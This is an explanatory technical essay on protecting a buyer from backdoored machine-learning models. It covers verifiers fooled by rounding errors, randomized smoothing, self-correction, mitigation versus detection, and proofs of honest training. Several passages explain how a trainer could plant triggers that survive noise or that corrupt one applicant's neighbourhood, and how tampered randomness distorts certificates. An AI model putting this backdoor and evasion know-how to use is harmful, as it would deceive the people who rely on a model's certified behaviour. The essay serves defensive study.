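Many exact verifiers rely on general-purpose optimisation software that makes rounding errors. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network that used these errors to mislead an exact verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested that network on a wider set of verifiers. Three that use such software gave false guarantees, while those that only propagate bounds did not.

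Szász and colleagues then studied a problem that remains even if the verifier makes no mistakes. A verifier normally proves something about the network as a mathematical formula, but the buyer runs the network on a particular machine, with particular software and numerical precision. Szász and colleagues modified a digit-recognition network so that its accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on these details.

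They made five such networks and tested each of eight well-known verifiers on four of them. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four. One verifier belongs to the same family as the software that produced the certified accuracies for AD-CERT and for Kaulen and colleagues' networks.

This does not cast much doubt on those published figures, because the researchers had no reason to train networks that deceive verifiers. It matters much more for a buyer who suspects the trainer. The result has two limits. One of the networks that every verifier missed never misbehaved under the conditions tested. Szász and colleagues also studied what verifiers miss, and did not try to show that someone reading the weights would miss the modification.

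Using exact arithmetic in the certifier does not solve this problem unless the buyer also runs the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest that the buyer instead run the network on hardware and software that always perform the same operations in the same order and at the same precision. Interval bounds that follow that order and round outwards are then sound for the network as it runs.

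Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of digits after the point, making it possible to put firm limits on rounding error. Szász and colleagues do not offer a working verifier of either kind, and they know of none that is sound when the order of operations can vary from run to run, as it often does on graphics processors. A bank that fixed its conditions would also have to repeat the certification whenever it changed its hardware or software.

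## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 result, compared this to using antibacterial gel without knowing whether your hands have germs. This kind of cleaning works only if the trigger is small or the right answers follow a simple pattern. Zamir also suggested that trainers could supply a proof that they had done nothing suspicious, but a proof helps only if the buyer knows which training algorithm to ask for.

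### Taking a vote among noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, the buyer makes many copies of an input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the delivered model on all the copies and takes the majority answer. This procedure is a new classifier, so the earlier limits on certifying a delivered model by queries alone do not apply to it.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how far the majority answer can be trusted. Vafa and colleagues give the formula for two classes. If a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, no change to the input of Euclidean length less than

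R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 and a 90% vote, the certified radius is about 0.32.

The formula holds for every model because it is derived for the worst case. Noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so their votes cannot differ much. The votes change fastest when a flat boundary separates the model's two answers. Moving the input a distance r straight towards that boundary reduces the winning share from Φ(R/σ) to Φ((R − r)/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

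In the earlier example with small pictures, the 512-bit signature changed a picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.089. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a picture with a 90% vote keeps at least 82% of the vote after the trainer adds the trigger. This noise is about 64 steps of 1/255, so it scrambles the last binary digit of every brightness value, and practically none of the noisy copies contains a valid signature. The longer Dilithium2 signature can change a picture by up to 0.55, so at the same noise level a picture would need a vote of about 98.6% to be sure of keeping a majority.

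The buyer can only estimate the vote from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the true share is at least about 0.867 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius from 0.32 to about 0.28. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Because it needs so many runs, smoothing is much slower than computing a certificate from the weights of a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which takes a single run. It also leaves a small chance of a false guarantee, but it needs no access to the weights and works with any architecture.

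More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of about 14, and a network not trained for noisy pictures may classify them badly. At very high noise levels, the smoothed classifier assigns every input to the same class.

Smoothing can fail safely, as it does with Fourier networks. With 100 input coordinates and σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 2.5. As calculated earlier, a change of that size makes a Fourier network's output almost independent of the original input. The votes therefore split about evenly, and the buyer gets no useful certificate.

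### What Theorem 7.1 guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version of smoothing in which the model h outputs a score between −1 and 1, and the buyer computes an averaged score h̃ over noisy copies of the input instead of counting votes. Their Theorem 7.1 has two parts.

- **Robustness.** For any inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.
- **Accuracy.** The average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input coordinates.

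The accuracy guarantee assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over some region and that the correct score changes by at most L for each unit of Euclidean distance. The robustness guarantee assumes nothing about the data or the model beyond the limits on the score, so it holds even if the trainer designed h to defeat it.

The printed proof of the robustness part contains a false inequality, ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² ≤ ‖v‖², which leaves out the cross term 2⟨u, v⟩. In one dimension with u = 3 and v = 1, the left side is 16 − 9 = 7 and the right side is 1. The theorem is still true, and a standard argument proves it with a better constant.

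1. Let r = ‖x − y‖. The averaged scores h̃(x) and h̃(y) weight the same model outputs by two different bell curves, one centred on x and the other on y.
2. Every output lies between −1 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most the total area between the curves.
3. The curves differ only along the line from x to y, and they cross halfway, at a distance r/2 from each centre. On each side of the crossing point, one curve has area Φ(r/2σ) and the other has 1 − Φ(r/2σ). The total area between them is therefore 2(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1).
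4. The standard bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), so Φ(t) is at most ½ + t/√(2π) for any positive t. Substituting t = r/2σ gives

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ √(2/π) · r/σ ≈ 0.80 r/σ.

The printed constant, e√2, is about 3.84, so the corrected proof gives a guarantee nearly five times as strong.

The number of queries the buyer needs to estimate h̃ does not depend on d. About 152,000 noisy copies are enough to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99.9% confidence, according to the 2022 paper's bound.

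### Trying the theorem's own example

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with inputs made of d yes-or-no values. They assume the model's average error is ε and L is at most 1/d^(3/4), and they set σ = ε · d^(1/4). The averaged model's error is then at most 3ε, and they conclude that changing the score drastically requires flipping on the order of √d values.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, these settings give L = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and an error guarantee of 0.15. The printed theorem limits the change in score to ¼ for input changes of length up to about 0.033, and the corrected constant extends this to about 0.157. But if yes and no are coded as 1 and 0, flipping a single answer is a change of length 1, which is longer than either limit covers. For a change of that length, the exact formula in step 3 allows the score to move by as much as 1.37 on a scale only 2 wide.

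The claim about √d is asymptotic. With the corrected constant and the same ε, the guarantee first covers one flip when the input has about 17 million coordinates. Covering the 513 flips of the signature backdoor would require more than 4 trillion coordinates.

The assumption about the correct score is also much stronger than it looks. No two inputs in this example are more than √10,000 = 100 apart, so with L = 0.001 the correct score varies by at most 0.1 across all inputs. Always answering with the midpoint of that range, without using the model, would give an error of at most 0.05, which is better than the 0.15 that the theorem guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues describe L as allowing a drastic change after d^(3/4) flips, but they are counting flips, while the theorem uses Euclidean distance.

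The buyer doesn't need the accuracy part of the theorem because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the buyer can smooth the model and then measure its accuracy on labelled data. If σ is too large for the task, the measured accuracy will be low, but the robustness guarantee still holds.

### Larger triggers and corrupted neighbourhoods

A trainer who expects the buyer to smooth the model can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would let a signature survive the noise that smoothing adds.

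In the earlier example with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs and σ = 0.5, the trainer could store each of the 512 signature bits and the target bit 15 times, using 7,695 inputs. Rounding a noisy value to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the wrong bit about 16% of the time, but the majority of 15 rounded values is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. All 513 bits would then be correct in about 63% of the noisy copies, which is enough to win the vote.

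This backdoor has drawbacks for the trainer. The noise also alters the rest of the application, so the signature cannot cover that part as it usually does. If the signature covers only the target bit, a customer can copy it from one application to another. The trigger also changes thousands of answers, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect buyers to have other ways of noticing changes that large. In photographs, however, a change of great length can be hard to notice. Shifting every value in an ImageNet photograph by 8/255 is a change of length about 12, while a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 certifies only changes up to a length of about 0.95.

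*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a trainer can also attack without a trigger, by corrupting the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one chosen input. In the bank's case, the trainer could make the model approve every application resembling a particular friend's. Almost no other applicants fall in that region, so the model's measured accuracy barely changes. Nearly all the noisy copies of the friend's application are approved, so the smoothed classifier approves it with a large certified radius. The certificate correctly guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer within that radius, but the answer is wrong. An outsider can do the same by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

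### Where the noise comes from

The radius formula is valid only if the noise is normal with the stated σ. If the buyer believes σ is 0.25 but the software supplies noise with a σ of 0.125, a 90% vote certifies a radius of only 0.16, while the buyer reports 0.32.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who can influence the random number generator but does not touch the model. Their simpler attack draws the noise from a different distribution, which distorts the certificates considerably but is fairly easy to detect. The subtler attack makes a very small change inside the generator. It made the smoothing procedure overestimate or underestimate robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the generator still passed NIST's randomness tests at their default settings.

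A buyer who smooths a model should therefore get the noise from a source the trainer does not control. If the trainer supplies the smoothing code along with the model, the certified radii are only as trustworthy as the trainer.

### Correcting an answer by asking different questions

With smoothing, the buyer queries the model close to the suspicious input, where the trainer may have corrupted every answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query it at points spread over the whole input space and work out the answer from the model's answers at those points. Their method adapts self-correction, an idea developed in the 1980s for programs that are right on most inputs and wrong on a few.

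Vafa and colleagues explain the idea with polynomials in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching a fixed prime. Suppose the correct output is 3a + 5b + 7 modulo 101, but the buyer knows only that the formula is linear. The buyer wants the output for a = 10 and b = 20, which should be 36, but the trainer has corrupted the model's output for this input, so it returns 90.

1. The buyer picks a random direction, say (4, 9), and takes two steps from the input, to (14, 29) and (18, 38).
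2. The model gives 93 for the first point and 49 for the second, both of which are correct.
3. A linear formula changes by the same amount at each step, so the value at the starting point is 2 × 93 − 49 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101.

Each of the two new points, taken separately, is equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on at most one input in six, each point has at most a one-in-six chance of a wrong answer, so both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure with 101 random directions and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to less than one in 1,000. For a polynomial of degree k, the buyer needs k + 1 points on each line, and the model can be wrong on at most one input in 3(k + 1).

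The trainer can't prevent this by corrupting the model's answers near (10, 20), because the buyer rarely asks about points there. To change the result, the trainer would have to corrupt the answers for a substantial share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

### Which models the method can clean

Real measurements don't wrap around, which makes the points harder to choose. A step in a random direction may leave the range of valid inputs, and points spaced evenly along a line are not typical inputs. In a 20-dimensional ball, only about one-millionth of the volume lies within half the radius of the center, so evenly spaced points would fall there far too often. A trainer could corrupt that small region without affecting the accuracy test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that the buyer can efficiently choose points on a line through the suspicious input so that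 each point is uniformly distributed over the valid range.

They prove that the buyer can clean models for three families of tasks.

| Correct outputs are close to | What the buyer gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | A clean answer for one input at a time | Errors grow by a factor of about 20n |
| A polynomial of degree k in n numbers | A clean answer for one input at a time | Errors grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k |
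| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | Requires labelled examples |

Cleaning with the linear method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model would take at least on the order of n examples. But the method greatly increases errors. When each input has 100 numbers, getting answers within 0.1 of the truth requires a delivered model that is within 0.00005 of the truth on nearly all inputs. The trainer also still fully controls where the cleaned answer falls within the permitted error.

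An improved version reduces both problems if the labels contain only random noise. Errors grow by a factor on the order of n^0.9 instead of n. The cleaned answer is also right on average for every input, so the trainer cannot push a chosen applicant's score consistently up or down.

The growth is far worse for polynomials. With 100 inputs and degree 2, (nk²)^k is already 160,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a loss that grows roughly as n^k is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

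The third family needs some explanation. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the rule "approve only if both answers are yes" equals

−½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab.

With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible products of answers. This rule uses only four of them, counting the constant, and each has a large coefficient. A function is Fourier-heavy if all its nonzero coefficients are reasonably large. Examples include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

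To clean such a model, the buyer queries it with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the important products, then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from trusted labelled data. Any accurate model must contain all the important products, because omitting one would noticeably reduce its accuracy. The cleaned model is therefore practically the same whichever accurate model the trainer delivered.

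Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security as requiring the cleaned model, or the cleaned answer, to be almost the same as one from a reference process that the trainer could not influence. The buyer has to assume only that the correct answers belong to the right family, and does not have to trust the delivered model, because its accuracy is easy to measure.

Cleaning can also provide a robustness guarantee. Suppose each cleaned answer is within 0.1 of a linear function that changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Then, whatever backdoor the model contains, the cleaned answers for two inputs 0.2 apart differ by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, except with negligible probability.

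This approach is limited because people use deep networks for tasks where no such simple rule is known. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no method can clean models for every kind of data. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. In April 2026, Vafa and colleagues still listed the basic questions as open, including what structure the data must have, whether self-correction could work for natural language, and whether it could be combined with smoothing.

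### When correcting is easier than detecting

The linear method corrects a triggered answer even if no efficient inspector could have found the backdoor. It also exposes the trigger when someone uses it. If the model's score for an application is far from the cleaned score, the model is wrong about that application, because of either a backdoor or an ordinary error. This is consistent with undetectability because the inspector in the definition has no triggered inputs to examine.

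Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask more generally whether correcting a bad answer can be easier than noticing it. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model and an attacker chooses inputs to fool it. A defender who uses detection must flag every input on which the model is wrong, while one who uses mitigation may instead supply a correct answer. Neither defender may flag many ordinary inputs.

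For classification, each kind of defence can provably be turned into the other. A defender who can supply correct answers can detect bad ones by comparing the model's answers with their own and flagging any disagreement, because each input has only one right answer.

In tasks such as writing text, an input may have many right answers, so a disagreement doesn't show that the model is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind in which mitigation is possible and detection is not.

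- Each input has a level, and a correct answer to an input at level k is itself an input about √k levels higher. Reaching level K takes on the order of K training examples.
- An attacker can feed the model its own answers repeatedly. If the trainer used a million examples, a few thousand rounds at most take the attacker past the highest level the model can handle.
- Half of the inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level. The defender cannot tell whether an encrypted input is too hard for the model, so detection fails.
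- The defender can still answer it. A special form of encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and about √K fresh examples, or 1,000 in this case, are enough to advance the input by the required number of levels.

The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions, and the task does not resemble anything people use models for. The proof also assumes that the trainer is honest. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are still equivalent for classification if the trainer may have planted a backdoor. A later version of the work replaces fresh examples with computing time. It constructs a task where an attacker can fool any fixed model, but not a defender who computes for a while after seeing the input.

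### Proving that training was honest

The buyer can also try to prevent the backdoor by requiring proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how such proofs usually work.

1. The trainer computes a short fingerprint of the data and the starting weights, called a commitment. The trainer cannot change them afterwards without the change showing.
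2. Software rewrites every operation of the training algorithm as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime.
3. The trainer proves that it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. Random challenges ensure that a false claim is almost certain to fail.

The random challenges let the verifier check a long calculation with little work. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of large sums, and the sumcheck protocol can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

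Many of these proofs are zero-knowledge, so the trainer can use them without revealing confidential data. If the confidential data belong to the buyer, Vafa and colleagues suggest secure two-party computation, in which the buyer and trainer run the algorithm jointly. The trainer then cannot depart from the algorithm or learn the buyer's data.

A valid proof rules out any backdoor that requires the trainer to change the algorithm, such as an added signature checker or a signal planted in the finished weights. It does not cover poisoned data, since the trainer can faithfully run the agreed algorithm on bad examples.

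The proof also concerns a rounded version of the calculation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing systems convert real numbers to rounded whole numbers and verify that calculation, which does not directly verify the exact result. The buyer should therefore agree on the rounding in advance and treat it as part of the algorithm.

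### Why the buyer must control the randomness

Such a proof would not rule out the Fourier backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues give three solutions.

The simplest approach is for the buyer to supply the random numbers. A short random seed is enough if both sides agree on a pseudorandom generator to expand it. For example, a 256-bit seed could determine all 76,800 first-layer weights in the Fourier network that Collins and colleagues built, which had 1,200 neurons with 64 inputs each. The proof would then show that the trainer used those weights.

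Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly. Each server commits to a random string, then they all reveal their strings and combine them. The combined string can have a 1 wherever two strings differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one server chose its string honestly, because the commitments stop the others from changing their strings after seeing that one.

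### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes far longer than the training it describes. The table gives reported times for a single training step and the time for 10,000 steps if the trainer proves them one after another at the same rate. The second and third rows cover fine-tuning methods that train a small addition to a language model and leave its original weights unchanged.

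| System | What the trainer proves | One step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training of VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes | About 104 days |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | 14–29 days |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on sequences of 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 47–87 hours |

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen. The Kaizen figure in the table comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the VeriLoRA figures come from Xia and colleagues. The last row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), where a laptop checks the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The systems use different hardware, models and security levels, so the table shows only the general scale of the resources they need.

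For VeriLoRA, Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. Liang and colleagues consider the computation needed to prove the full training of a large language model prohibitive. Proofs of fine-tuning need less computation partly because they take the original model as given. If that model came from an untrusted trainer and already had a backdoor, even a perfect proof of honest fine-tuning would not remove it.

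Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by having the trainer prove only how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on that data. The proof takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training was. This procedure stops the trainer from tailoring the model to the test or reporting a false score. But an undetectable backdoor does not lower the score, so a bank worried about backdoors would learn no more than it could by running an accuracy test itself.

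Some ways to check the training itself take less computation, but they require other forms of trust or give weaker evidence. Special hardware can produce a signed record of what it ran, if the buyer trusts the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the same training and resolve any disagreement, which works if at least one of them is honest. A buyer can also rerun a sample of the steps from saved copies of the weights. But checking 100 of 10,000 steps would miss a single dishonest step 99% of the time, and one step is enough to replace the weights.

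### When the trainer chooses the algorithm

All of this assumes the buyer knows which algorithm the trainer should run, but the bank in the original example has no experts and leaves that choice to the trainer.

A malicious trainer could propose an algorithm that produces a backdoored model, then prove that it ran that algorithm. The code might include a signature checker labeled as input validation. Honest randomness would not help, because the backdoor would be part of the agreed algorithm.

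*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training show only that the trainer followed some public algorithm and do not hide the training process, so a bank could hire an independent expert to review it. Reading a training program may be much easier than inspecting millions of weights, especially if the bank accepts only standard components and settings. But trainers often regard their methods as trade secrets, and the reviewer would need much of the expertise the bank was trying to buy. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case "considerably harder to handle" and leave it to future work.
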